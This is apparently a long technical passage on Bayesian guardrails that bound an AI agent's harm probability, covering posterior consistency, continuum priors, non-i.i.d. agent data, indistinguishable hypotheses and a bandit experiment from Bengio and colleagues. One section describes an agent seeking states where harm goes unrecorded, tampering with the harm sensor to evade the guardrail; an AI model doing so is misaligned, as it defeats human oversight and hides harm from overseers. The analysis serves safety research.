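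Cohen and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the truth. They concede that this weight has to be estimated and that they can't offer general guidance, because the answer depends entirely on the prior. In their toy example, a program imitates a travel agent whose clients leave if the recommendations start to look wrong. The program has about half a million hypotheses and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$, roughly eight orders of magnitude below an equal share of the prior weight. In 20 trials of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent for help about 487 times on average, and no client left.

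They also propose learning from the demonstrator first, then treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. This doesn't change the calculation, because the set depends only on current weights. But it gives a better guarantee to someone who waits before acting on the bound, because the probability that the truth leaves the set later is at most $\alpha$ divided by its weight at the end of the wait. That weight is usually much larger than the original one, unless most of the hypotheses behave almost identically during the wait. The true hypothesis's weight is still unknown, though. After 400 runs and 20 collisions, the engineers can say that the 5% rate is unlikely to be excluded later if it is true. If the 20% rate were true, these results would be extraordinarily unlikely and would have left it with so little weight that the guarantee would be worthless.

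Another rule doesn't require knowing the truth's prior weight. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, keep each hypothesis whose posterior weight is more than $\delta$ times its prior weight. By the same fact that underlies Proposition 4.4, the truth stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. They developed the rule for drawing items from a finite population, but it works wherever one can compute a posterior. A poor prior makes the set larger but doesn't invalidate it, and they suggest a uniform prior for users who don't know where the truth lies. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for any prior that doesn't depend on the data.

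With $\delta = 0.05$, the engineers would keep the 1% rate while its weight is above 0.03, the 5% rate while its weight is above 0.015, and the 20% rate while its weight is above 0.005. They no longer need to apply one strict limit to all three rates to protect the least favoured one. In the coin example with $\delta = 0.1$, the false hypothesis is dropped when its weight falls below 0.05, which happens after 145 tosses, as before.

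This set also shrinks to the truth for a finite class, but it may not for an infinite one. In the fair coin example, suppose the rivals' chances of heads are $1/2 + 1/k$ and every rival predicts certain harm from some untested action. After any number of tosses, the odds of some rivals have barely changed, so they pass the test against their own prior weights, however tiny those were, and the bound stays at 100%. By contrast, with a fixed $\alpha$ just under 0.05 and prior weights proportional to $1/k^2$, the rivals' combined odds against the fair coin are too small for any of them to qualify after about 1,000 tosses in the median case.

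## Hypothesis classes with a continuum of members

Every bound so far requires the true hypothesis to have positive prior weight. The engineers' list of 1%, 5% and 20% meets this requirement if it includes the robot's collision rate, but the rate could be any number between 0 and 1. To allow for all of them, the engineers can use a *uniform prior*, which gives every interval of rates a weight equal to its length. The rates from 4% to 6% then have a combined weight of 2%, but each single rate has prior weight 0, and therefore posterior weight 0 whatever the data.

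Bayes' rule still works, with densities in place of weights, but the earlier tools don't. The product of posterior weight and harm probability is 0 for every hypothesis, so it no longer singles out a cautious hypothesis. Using the density instead of the weight makes the answer depend on how the hypotheses are labeled. For example, after 20 clean runs, density times collision rate is largest at a rate of 4.8%. If the engineers keep the same prior but label each hypothesis by the logarithm of its rate, the maximum moves to 9.1%. The high-posterior set also fails, because its guarantee needs an $\alpha$ below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is now 0.

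We can still ask whether the posterior weight of every *neighbourhood* of the truth tends to 1. For the robot, the weight on every interval around 5%, such as 4.9% to 5.1%, would have to tend to 1.

### The step that fails

In the countable case, Doob's argument ended with a sum over the hypotheses that equals zero. For a continuum, the sum becomes an integral over the prior:

$$0 = \int P(\text{failure} \mid \tau)\, dP(\tau).$$

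The integral of a nonnegative function can be zero even if the function is positive somewhere, as long as the set where it is positive has prior weight 0. Here each individual hypothesis has prior weight 0, so the theorem can't exclude failure at the true hypothesis, $\tau^*$. Bengio and colleagues identify this step from almost every possible truth to a particular one as the place where their proof needs countability.

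Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives an example with one exceptional parameter value. The parameter $\theta$ lies between 1 and 2, and observations are uniform on the interval from 0 to $2/\theta$, except that for $\theta = 1$ they are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. If the prior on $\theta$ is uniform and the truth is $\theta = 1$, the posterior concentrates near $\theta = 2$, because those hypotheses spread the observations over an interval barely longer than 1. Predictions of new observations become accurate, but the conclusion about $\theta$ is as far from the truth as the range allows. If the prior gives $\theta = 1$ positive probability, the posterior concentrates there instead.

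Miller notes that the exceptional set has zero volume when the parameters are finitely many real numbers and the prior density is positive everywhere. But he warns that in an infinite-dimensional class, the set can be very large even for a prior that looks sensible.

### How a posterior can settle on a false hypothesis

Freedman's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) studies observations that take separate values, like the faces of a die. If the number of possible values is finite, the posterior concentrates at the truth exactly when the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. The robot's uniform prior meets this condition for every rate. If the number of possible values is infinite, the condition is not sufficient. Freedman showed that for any false distribution, some prior meets the condition and still leads the posterior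 to that false distribution. In the version described in Diaconis and Freedman's *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986), the truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) explains an idea from Freedman's later proof, which the following simplified example applies to the same two distributions. Suppose the robot records a fault code after each run, and the code can be any positive integer. Under the truth, code $k$ has probability $p(k) = \tfrac14 (\tfrac34)^{k-1}$. Half the prior weight is on the false hypothesis $Q$, with probabilities $\tfrac34(\tfrac14)^{k-1}$. The other half is divided among hypotheses $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$, where $P_m$ matches the truth except that code $m$ never occurs and the other codes share its probability.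 As $m$ grows, $p(m)$ shrinks to zero and $P_m$ approaches the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior weight.

Each observation typically multiplies the odds of the truth against $Q$ by 9, and the odds of $P_m$ against $Q$ by almost as much, until code $m$ appears. Code $m$ eventually does appear, and the weight of $P_m$ then drops to 0 and stays there. Whether $P_m$ overtakes $Q$ before that depends on its prior weight. Let this weight be proportional to $e^{-m/p(m)}$. For $m = 10$, the prior odds of $P_{10}$ against $Q$ are about $e^{-529}$, and $P_{10}$ needs roughly 241 observations without code 10 to overcome these odds. Code 10 takes 53 observations on average to appear, and the probability that it is absent from the first 241 is about 1%. For general $m$, the probability of overtaking falls roughly like $e^{-m/2.2}$. So with probability 1, only finitely many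 of the $P_m$ ever overtake $Q$, and the weight of each of those later drops to 0. The posterior weight of $Q$ tends to 1.

If an action is safe under $Q$ but dangerous under the truth, any region that holds 99% of the posterior will eventually consist of $Q$ alone, apart from hypotheses with negligible weight, and the harm bound will be zero. If the prior weights of the $P_m$ only halved from one $m$ to the next, the evidence would easily outweigh this decline and the posterior would concentrate near the truth. Positive prior weight near the truth is therefore not enough, because the weight may shrink too fast as the hypotheses approach the truth.

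In a 1965 sequel, Freedman proved that this behaviour is typical in a topological sense. For most pairs of a truth and a prior, the expected posterior weight of every open set of hypotheses comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, so the posterior never settles. "Most" is topological here, not probabilistic, and people choose priors deliberately, so the result does not imply that a chosen prior is likely to behave this way. Diaconis and Freedman point out that for distributions on the integers, the widely used Dirichlet priors are consistent whatever the truth is, and that one can approximate any prior by another with this property.

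Freedman and Diaconis took more seriously the reply that nobody would use Freedman's priors. Their 1983 paper, *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, had shown that mixing a well-behaved prior with a point mass, a common way to test a special hypothesis, can destroy consistency. In their 1986 example, an unknown quantity is measured with symmetric errors of unknown distribution. The quantity has a normal prior, and the error distribution has a Dirichlet prior built on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. When the true value is 0, for some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate ends up near a wrong value $\gamma$ about half the time and near $-\gamma$ the other half. This happens because the posterior effectively treats the errors as Cauchy, and that mistaken assumption favours the wrong locations. The ordinary mean or median of the measurements would have converged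 to the true value.

### Schwartz's two conditions

The condition missing from Freedman's examples appeared in print in the same year as his sequel. Schwartz proved that the posterior weight of a neighbourhood $V$ of $\tau^*$ tends to 1 with probability 1 if two things hold:

1. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the prior gives positive weight to the hypotheses $\tau$ in $V$ with $D(\tau^* \| \tau) < \varepsilon$.
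2. Some sequence of tests can tell $\tau^*$ from the hypotheses outside $V$, with error probabilities that tend to 0 uniformly over all those hypotheses.

To see why these suffice, write the posterior weight outside $V$ as a ratio of two integrals:

$$P(V^c \mid Z_{1:t}) = \frac{\int_{V^c} \prod_{i=1}^t \frac{p_\tau(Z_i)}{p_{\tau^*}(Z_i)}\, dP(\tau)}{\int \prod_{i=1}^t \frac{p_\tau(Z_i)}{p_{\tau^*}(Z_i)}\, dP(\tau)}.$$

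By the law of large numbers, a hypothesis with relative entropy below $\varepsilon$ contributes at least about $e^{-\varepsilon t}$ to the denominator. The prior gives such hypotheses positive weight for every $\varepsilon$, so the denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The tests control the numerator. If a test works at all, running it on separate blocks of the data and taking a vote makes the errors fall like $e^{-ct}$ for some $c > 0$. On logs where the vote accepts $\tau^*$, the average of the numerator under the truth is the prior-weighted probability that the vote accepts $\tau^*$ on data from a hypothesis outside $V$, which is at most $e^{-ct}$. The vote always accepts $\tau^*$ from some point on, so choosing $\varepsilon$ smaller than $c$ sends the ratio to 0.

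The robot's uniform prior meets both conditions. If the true rate is 5%, the rates with relative entropy below 0.001 run from about 4.1% to 6.0%, and their total prior weight is 0.019. For the test, the engineers can compare the observed frequency of collisions with 5%. In the fault-code example, every $P_m$ gives probability 0 to a code that occurs, so the relative entropy is infinite for every $P_m$ and the first condition fails.

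The first condition isn't necessary. The halving weights violate it too, yet they lead to the truth. In another example, from Kleijn, observations fall in an interval of length 1 at an unknown location. The relative entropy between any two different locations is infinite, because some observations that are possible under one are impossible under the other, but the posterior still converges to the true location.

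Whether the second condition holds depends on how we define a neighbourhood. Suppose $V$ contains the hypotheses that give one chosen event nearly the right probability. Kleijn notes that Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency strays from its probability, always supplies the test in this case. So the first condition alone ensures that the posterior eventually gives approximately the right probability to any event chosen in advance. A guardrail needs more, because the system it supervises may propose an action in any context. We therefore want $V$ to contain only hypotheses close to the truth in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the same event.

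For such neighbourhoods the tests may not exist, because a very flexible class contains hypotheses that fit any particular log by luck. Barron and colleagues replace the tests with a requirement that the prior not put much weight near distributions with very rough densities, such as those that jump at every data point. Under this requirement and Schwartz's first condition, the posterior weight of every Hellinger neighbourhood tends to 1 with probability 1. The same holds for every total variation neighbourhood, because the total variation distance never exceeds the Hellinger distance.

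### How fast the neighbourhoods can shrink

In 2000, Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, turned these conditions into rates. Take a sequence of distances $\varepsilon_t$ that tends to 0 slowly enough that $t\varepsilon_t^2$ tends to infinity. Their main theorem has three conditions, for some constant $C > 0$ and some part $\mathcal{M}_t$ of the class:

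1. $\mathcal{M}_t$ contains at most $e^{t\varepsilon_t^2}$ hypotheses that are all at least $\varepsilon_t$ apart.
2. The prior weight outside $\mathcal{M}_t$ is at most $e^{-(C+4)t\varepsilon_t^2}$.
3. The prior weight of the hypotheses very near the truth is at least $e^{-Ct\varepsilon_t^2}$. "Very near" means that the log-likelihood ratio $\log(p_{\tau^*}/p_\tau)$ has a mean and a mean square of at most $\varepsilon_t^2$ under the truth.

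The posterior weight of hypotheses further than $M\varepsilon_t$ from the truth then tends to 0 in probability, if the constant $M$ is large enough. The first condition limits the size of the class, and the third ensures that the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses near the truth. The two are compatible because a prior spread evenly over $e^{t\varepsilon_t^2}$ small balls would give each a weight of about $e^{-t\varepsilon_t^2}$.

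The best possible rate follows from the first condition by counting distinguishable hypotheses. With a fixed number of parameters, their number grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$, which gives a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ times a logarithmic factor. A refined version of the theorem removes this factor. For densities of $d$ variables with $s$ bounded derivatives, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses is roughly $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$, and setting this equal to $t\varepsilon^2$ gives $\varepsilon = t^{-s/(2s+d)}$. Achieving this rate requires a suitable prior.

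| Hypothesis class | Typical distance after $t$ observations | Extra data for a tenfold smaller distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model, fixed number of parameters | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
| Densities of one variable, one derivative | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Densities of ten variables, one derivative | $t^{-1/12}$ | a trillion times |

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a smooth model with finitely many parameters approaches a normal distribution if the prior density is continuous and positive around the truth. This distribution is centred at the best-fitting parameter value and has variance $1/(t\,I)$, where the Fisher information $I$ measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. For a collision rate $r$, $I = 1/(r(1-r))$. After 400 runs with 20 collisions, the approximation has mean 5% and standard deviation 1.09%, which puts 99% of the weight below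 7.5%. The exact figure with the uniform prior is 8.1%, so the approximation still somewhat understates the upper tail.

### A bound from a region

The natural replacement for the high-posterior set is a region with, say, 99% of the posterior weight. The bound on harm is the largest harm probability under any hypothesis in the region.

With a uniform prior and $k$ collisions in $t$ runs, the posterior is the Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $t-k+1$, a formula that *Some Frequentist Results on Posterior Distributions on Infinite-dimensional Parameter Spaces* traces to Bayes himself. If all $t$ runs are clean, the density at rate $r$ is $(t+1)(1-r)^t$, and the posterior probability that the rate exceeds $u$ is $(1-u)^{t+1}$. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives the 99% upper limit

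$$u = 1 - 0.01^{1/(t+1)}.$$

The upper limit on the rate is 19.7% after 20 clean runs, 17.5% after 23 and 1.14% after 400. The engineers' cautious hypothesis gave 1% after 23 clean runs. If the true rate is 5%, the limit first falls below it after 89 clean runs, which happen with probability 1.04%.

This guarantee holds at a single moment, whereas Proposition 4.5 covered every moment. If an engineer recalculates the limit after each run, then with probability 1 it will fall below the true rate infinitely often, because chance fluctuations keep exceeding any fixed number of standard deviations. The rule of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas carries over to densities and restores the guarantee for every moment. It keeps every rate whose posterior density is more than $\delta$ times its prior density, which for clean logs gives an upper limit of $1 - (\delta/(t+1))^{1/t}$.

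| Clean runs | 99% upper limit at that moment | Limit valid at all times, $\delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.7% | 31.8% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| 400 | 1.1% | 2.6% |

A region bound converges to the true harm probability if the region is the smallest ball with 99% of the posterior weight, measured by a distance for which the posterior is consistent, and the harm probability varies continuously with the hypothesis. Once the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the true hypothesis $\tau^*$ also holds 99%, the smallest one has a radius of at most $\varepsilon$. The two balls must overlap, since they would otherwise hold 198% of the weight together, so every hypothesis in the region is within $3\varepsilon$ of $\tau^*$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the region shrinks to $\tau^*$, and by continuity the largest harm probability in it converges to the true one. Consistency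 alone isn't enough, because one can add any set of zero weight, even one containing distant hypotheses that predict harm with certainty, to a region without changing its posterior weight.

Continuity matters for the posterior average too. Kleijn proves that the posterior is consistent at the truth exactly when the posterior average of every bounded continuous function converges to the function's value at the truth. Suppose that, in Schwartz's example, harm is certain if $\theta = 1$ and impossible otherwise. If $\theta = 1$ is true, the posterior probability of harm is 0 after any number of observations. This could not happen under a countable prior with positive weight on the truth, however harm depended on the hypothesis.

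### Rare contexts

We can't just assume continuity, but we can prove a version of it when the log records both the context and the harm. Let $C$ be the event that context $x$ occurs in an observation, and $A$ the event that it occurs and harm follows. The harm probability in this context under $\tau$ is $h_\tau = P_\tau(A)/P_\tau(C)$, and under the truth it is $h^* = P_{\tau^*}(A)/P_{\tau^*}(C)$. Suppose the total variation distance between $\tau$ and $\tau^*$ is $d$. Then

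$$P_{\tau^*}(C)\,(h_\tau - h^*) = h_\tau\,\big(P_{\tau^*}(C) - P_\tau(C)\big) + \big(P_\tau(A) - P_{\tau^*}(A)\big).$$

Multiplying out the right side confirms this, because $h_\tau P_\tau(C) = P_\tau(A)$. Each difference in brackets is at most $d$ in size, and $h_\tau$ is at most 1, so

$$|h_\tau - h^*| \leq \frac{2d}{P_{\tau^*}(C)}.$$

Suppose the posterior has narrowed the candidates to hypotheses within $d = 0.001$ of the truth. If the robot passes a glass door on one run in a hundred, the harm probability at the door is known to within 0.2. If it passes the door on one run in a thousand, the margin is 2, which is uninformative for a probability. Splitting the right side more carefully, into harmful and harmless occurrences of the context, removes the factor 2. The margins become 0.1 and 1, and the second is still uninformative.

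The inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the true hypothesis makes a context of probability 0.001 harmless, and a rival differs only in making it always harmful. The distance between the two is exactly 0.001. For a context that never occurs under the distribution that produced the data, the inequality gives no bound, however close the hypotheses are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in a footnote, where they derive transition probabilities only for state-action pairs with positive probability.

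Total variation covers every context at once, so bounding it tightly takes many observations. Reaching a distance of 0.001 takes on the order of a million observations in a smooth model with a few parameters, and on the order of a billion for densities with one derivative. If the engineers are worried only about the glass door, they can count how often harm occurs there. The robot passes the door about 100 times in 10,000 runs, which is enough to estimate the harm probability there to within about 0.1. The inequality is useful for contexts that nobody has singled out beforehand, but its guarantee weakens in proportion to how rare they are.

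### Whether the region contains the truth

The *coverage* of a region is how often it contains the truth over repeated datasets. For smooth models with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that a region with 99% of the posterior weight has 99% coverage in the limit of infinite data. In infinite-dimensional models, its coverage can be far from 99%, even when the posterior is consistent.

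A simple example shows how the gap arises. Suppose we want to estimate $K$ numbers, each with a standard normal prior, and we measure each once with standard normal error. Suppose also that every true number is 1.5. The posterior for each number is normal, centred at half its measurement, with variance 1/2. Consider the ball around the posterior centre that holds 99% of the posterior probability. It contains the truth 98.4% of the time for $K = 1$, about 5% of the time for $K = 100$, and almost never for $K = 10{,}000$.

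Halving the measurements pulls the posterior's centre towards 0, so the average squared error per number is 0.81 rather than the 0.5 that the posterior implies. Chance error hides this discrepancy when there is only one number, but it averages out over many numbers and the discrepancy remains. In a model with a fixed number of parameters, more data would eventually outweigh the prior and remove the pull. An infinite-dimensional model always has further parameters for which the data are no more informative than the prior.

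If the numbers were drawn from the prior, the coverage would be exactly 99%, but for $K = 100$ a list whose average square is at least 2.25 has a prior probability of less than one in a billion. As with Doob's theorem, the guarantee holds on average over the prior and can fail for a particular true list. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) proves asymptotically exact coverage averaged over both the parameter and the data, whereas an operator whose machine faces one fixed world wants the coverage in that world.

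Coverage at a fixed truth depends heavily on the model. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021) studies a popular prior for distributions over many categories. The posterior is consistent, but for some truths it has a bias that shrinks too slowly, and in simulations the coverage can be arbitrarily low unless the bias is corrected. Coverage can also fail in finite-dimensional models if the posterior is not the standard one. *Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2026), on models of how a chosen percentile of an outcome depends on other variables, proves that for one type of posterior the coverage tends to zero. That posterior narrows around a point much farther from the truth than the posterior is wide.

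Other recent theorems are more encouraging. *Generalized Bayes in Conditional Moment Restriction Models* (2025) obtains asymptotically exact coverage in an infinite-dimensional model, for quantities that depend linearly on the unknown function and with a particular weighting of the data. In *Hyperparameter Selection via Early Stopping for Bayesian Semilinear PDEs* (2025), a condition on the prior raises the coverage to 100%, which is safe but may make the region larger than necessary. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) comes closest to a harm bound because its limits are one-sided, as a ceiling on risk would be. These limits have valid asymptotic coverage for any settings of the prior if the number of possible features is finite. If it is infinite, the theorem also requires the probabilities of rare features to fall off in a regular way. The settings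 still affect how well the limits perform on a finite sample.

Kleijn's general repair is to enlarge the region. Suppose the posterior weight within some distance $\varepsilon_t$ of the truth $\tau^*$ tends to 1. Once that weight exceeds 1%, a region with 99% of the posterior weight must contain a hypothesis within $\varepsilon_t$ of $\tau^*$, because the two weights add up to more than 1. Adding every hypothesis within $\varepsilon_t$ of the region therefore brings $\tau^*$ inside, and the largest harm probability over the enlarged region is at least the true one. To do this, the engineers need to know $\varepsilon_t$, including its constant. For a flexible class, $\varepsilon_t$ depends on how smooth the true distribution is, which they can't determine from the data without further assumptions.

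## What the data must be like

Proposition 3.1 requires independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two hypotheses predict the same observations. A machine that acts in the world easily violates both requirements, and a violation of the second may be undetectable from the data.

### Independent draws from an acting agent

When the data come from an agent, Bengio and colleagues treat each observation as a transition, made up of a state, the action the agent took there and the next state. A hypothesis then gives the probability of each next state and how often the agent visits each state. Successive transitions are not independent, because each one begins where the previous one ended. To get i.i.d. data, one has to run the agent through many separate rollouts under a fixed behaviour policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then sample transitions from those rollouts at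 random.

The recipe works exactly if each rollout supplies one transition, taken at a random step. The rollouts don't influence one another, so the draws are independent and identically distributed. The recipe doesn't work if someone draws many transitions from a small pool. Suppose the robot has made 100 runs with 2 collisions. If its true collision rate is 5%, it has a 12% chance of 2 or fewer collisions in 100 runs. The odds of the 1% rate against the true rate are then about 4.6 to 1. An engineer who draws 10,000 records at random from those 100, and updates on each one, will see about 200 collisions and end up with odds of about $10^{36}$ to 1 in favour of the wrong rate. The draws are independent, but they follow the pool's 2% collision rate instead of the route's 5%.

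An agent that learns does not produce independent, identically distributed data, because its policy changes with what it has seen. If a robot avoids a corridor after a collision there, its next observation depends on the last one. A guardrail has the same effect even when the agent never learns, because the bound on harm changes with the data and determines which actions the agent may take.

In the robot example, the robot can collide on the slow route only if the 20% hypothesis is true, and then it collides on one run in ten. Suppose the guardrail covers only the fast route, with a threshold of 2%, and the true collision rate there is 1%. The cautious hypothesis is 20% at first, so the guardrail sends the robot to the slow route. After three clean slow runs, the cautious hypothesis is 5%. More slow runs can't lower it further, because every slow run is clean under both the 1% and 5% hypotheses,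 so their odds stay at 2 to 1 and the bound stays at 5%. The guardrail blocks the fast route forever, although its risk is half the threshold, because the robot could gather the evidence to unblock that route only by taking it.

### When the evidence runs out

Adaptive choices do not by themselves rule out posterior concentration. If every hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to the agent's next action, given the record so far, those probabilities cancel from the posterior odds and only the outcomes affect them. But with i.i.d. data, each observation adds the same positive amount on average to the log odds of the truth against a given rival. With adaptive choices, that amount can shrink over time, and the total may stay finite however long the agent runs.

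Suppose a robot takes the fast route on run $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ and the slow route otherwise. It will take the fast route only about 1.6 times in total on average, so it will never collect enough data to distinguish a rate of 1% there from a rate of 5%. If the probability is $1/t$ instead, the robot takes the fast route infinitely often and the posterior concentrates. But the first million runs include only about 14 fast ones, and collecting the 128 that the engineers needed on average for odds of 100 to 1 would take around $10^{55}$ runs.

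Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example in Remark B.2 of the published version. Two hypotheses differ only in the probabilities they give the first observation. That observation is always 1 under the false hypothesis, while under the true one it is 1 with a small probability, say 0.1, and otherwise 0. Every later observation is a fair coin toss under both.

The two hypotheses start with equal prior weights. The first observation has a 90% chance of being 0, which rules out the false hypothesis immediately. In the other 10% of cases it is 1, and the true hypothesis's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/11. The weight then stays at 1/11 forever, because each later toss multiplies both weights by the same number. The observations are independent, so the example breaks only the requirement that they share one distribution.

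Losing independence alone causes a similar problem. If every run copied the outcome of the first, each run would have the same collision probability, but the engineers would learn nothing after the first run. If that run ended in a collision, their weights on the three rates would stay at 0.146, 0.366 and 0.488 permanently.

The two harm bounds differ in Remark B.2. Suppose an action has a harm probability of 50% under the truth and 10% under the false hypothesis. After a first observation of 1, the products of weight and harm probability are 0.045 for the truth and 0.091 for the false hypothesis. The cautious hypothesis is therefore the false one, so the bound is 10% and no further data will correct it. The high-posterior set with $\alpha$ just under 0.05 still contains the truth, whose share is 0.091, and gives a bound of 50%. Proposition 4.5 is meant for cases like this, and the remark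 is in the paper to show that the result behind the proposition can't be improved. That result is that the truth keeps at least a fraction $\delta$ of its prior weight with probability $1-\delta$. In the example, if the truth's prior weight is small, its weight falls to nearly that fraction with probability $\delta$.

The published paper cites Remark B.1 to support its claim that the i.i.d. condition is necessary, but the remark doesn't show this. Its observations are independent tosses of a fair coin, and the posterior fails to settle because the prior gives the fair coin no weight. In the 2024 preprint, the same sentence cites the example with one informative observation, so the published reference is probably a slip. The condition is necessary only in the sense that the theorem doesn't hold in general without it. The posterior may still concentrate for particular data that are not i.i.d.,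 as it does for the robot with the $1/t$ schedule.

### Hypotheses that agree on everything observed

Observations affect a hypothesis's weight only through the probabilities it gave them. If two hypotheses give the same probabilities, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor each time, so their odds stay at the prior odds however long the log becomes. This is a problem only when the two hypotheses disagree about harm.

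That situation is built into one of the interpretations that Bengio and colleagues propose. They split the harm probability into two parts, what happens next and whether that outcome is harmful:

$$P(H=1 \mid s, a, \tau) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s, a)\, P_{\text{harm}}(H = 1 \mid s').$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the proposed action and $s'$ the next state. The second factor might come from a record of harm in the data or from a language model that has learned human preferences and judges each outcome, "perhaps unreliably". If the data never record harm, observations of ordinary events cannot distinguish two hypotheses that have the same first factor but different second factors.

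We can work out what the bounds are still worth. Merge all the hypotheses that match the truth's observations into a single one with their combined prior weight. Proposition 3.1 applies to the merged class, so for i.i.d. data this group ends up with almost all the posterior weight, and each member keeps its prior share of it. Let $a$ be the prior weight of the truth, $b$ that of a twin, and $h^* > 0$ and $h'$ their harm probabilities. In the long run, the rule can select the twin only if $b\,h' \geq a\,h^*$, which rearranges to

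$$h' \geq \frac{a}{b}\, h^*.$$

If the truth has at least as much prior weight as each of its twins, the bound is still eventually high enough. If some twin has twice as much prior weight as the truth, the bound may remain too low forever, by a factor of up to two.

Suppose the robot's engineers log collisions but care about injuries, and they split the 5% hypothesis in two. In the severe version, with prior weight 0.1, one collision in ten injures somebody, so the injury rate is 0.5% per run. In the mild version, with prior weight 0.2, six collisions in a hundred do, so the rate is 0.3%. After many runs the severe version has a third of the weight and the mild one has two thirds. Multiplying each weight by its injury rate gives 0.167% for the severe version and 0.2% for the mild one, so the cautious hypothesis is the mild one and the bound is 0.3%. The high-posterior set contains both versions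 and gives 0.5%, and the posterior average is 0.37%. These three numbers don't depend on which version is true, because the log can't distinguish them. If the severe version is true, the cautious bound stays too low however many runs are logged, and if the mild one is true, the set's bound stays too high. Only a log that includes injuries, or a good reason to change the prior, would help.

Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 allow for this, since Bengio and colleagues drop the requirement that hypotheses be distinct when they leave the i.i.d. setting. The set still protects against bounds that are too low, but it is no longer guaranteed to become exact.

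### Harm and the record of harm

In the paper's example of such a pair, the data can lower the odds of the right answer. The two hypotheses differ only in the harm variable, which equals 1 under the first when harm has occurred and under the second when harm has been recorded. As long as the recorder works, the two values are the same and the odds don't move. If the recorder ever fails, the observation follows the second hypothesis, and the odds of the first are expected to fall, "perhaps dramatically".

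Suppose the robot has a bump sensor that logs collisions, the two hypotheses start with equal weight, and the sensor then comes loose and logs nothing. The "occurred" hypothesis still assigns a 5% probability to a logged collision on each run, while the "recorded" hypothesis, which allows for loose sensors, assigns probability 0. Each run with no logged collision therefore multiplies the odds of the "occurred" hypothesis by 0.95. After 104 runs, it drops out of the high-posterior set with $\alpha$ just under 0.005. The bound on harm for another run is then 0, although the robot still hits something on one run in twenty.

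In this case the cautious hypothesis does better. The "recorded" hypothesis assigns zero probability of harm to a run with a loose sensor, so its product is 0 and the "occurred" hypothesis has the larger product, with a bound of 5%. The overcaution that kept a harmless action blocked forever in the coin example is useful here. It would stop helping if the loose sensor caught an occasional collision, because the product for the "recorded" hypothesis would then be positive and would eventually become the larger one.

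An agent might also cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues describe a state with two components, one of which determines whether harm is recorded, except at some hard-to-reach values of the other. An agent could seek out those values so that harm goes unrecorded. Their proposed defence relies on the situation before the first failure, when the "occurred" and "recorded" hypotheses still have their original odds and the probability that the set has always contained both tends to 1 as $\alpha$ tends to 0. If the "occurred" hypothesis counts tampering with the recorder as harmful, the guardrail can refuse the first act of tampering, and by the same reasoning it can do so at every later step.

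This requires the tampering to be an action that somebody submits to the guardrail. If a sensor works loose by itself, nobody has submitted an action, and from then on the evidence counts against the right hypothesis, as in the example above.

### The exploding bandit

In the experiment with a *bandit* (a slot machine with several arms), the agent's choices of arm determine the data it gets, and it plays under four guardrails. Each of the ten arms has ten features, present or absent, which the agent can see. A hidden vector marks each feature with a one or a zero, and an arm's average reward is the number of its present features marked with a one. Actual rewards are normally distributed around that average with variance 1. The computer draws the features and the hidden vector at random at the start of each episode. Each of the 1,024 possible vectors is a hypothesis, and the agent begins with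 equal weight on all of them.

The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{r/2}$, where $r$ is its expected reward. An episode lasts 25 pulls unless a reward above a threshold $E$ causes an explosion and ends it early. Higher rewards therefore bring more danger, which Bengio and colleagues intend as a model of conflicts such as the one between profit and safety.

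Before each pull, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a rejection threshold $C$, and the episode ends if no arm is left. Four guardrails supply the estimate:

- the harm probability of the cautious hypothesis (Proposition 3.3),
- the maximum over the high-posterior set (Proposition 4.5), for various values of $\alpha$,
- the posterior average,
- the true harm probability, which a real guardrail couldn't know and which serves as a benchmark.

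The researchers reported the experiment first in the preprint and again, with a different explosion threshold, in the published version.

| | Preprint, August 2024 | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion threshold $E$ | highest average reward among the episode's own arms | the expected value of that highest average |
| True harm probability | no explosions at strict $C$, moderately many at $C = 0.1$ | almost none at strict $C$, many at $C = 0.1$ |
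| Posterior average | none at strict $C$, slightly more than the benchmark at looser $C$ | none at strict $C$, frequent at looser $C$ |
| Set, $\alpha$ near 1 | rarely rejects, early explosions, little reward | rarely rejects, frequent explosions, more reward up to a point |
| Set, middling $\alpha$ | similar to the posterior average | similar, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Set, $\alpha$ near 0 | rejects almost everything | rejects almost everything |
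| Cautious hypothesis | as conservative as the set with low $\alpha$ | as conservative as the set with low $\alpha$ |

The preprint's threshold depends on the hidden vector, so anyone who knew the threshold would know something about the vector before the first pull. The published threshold avoids this problem. The main pattern is the same in both versions, although the posterior average looks worse in the published one.

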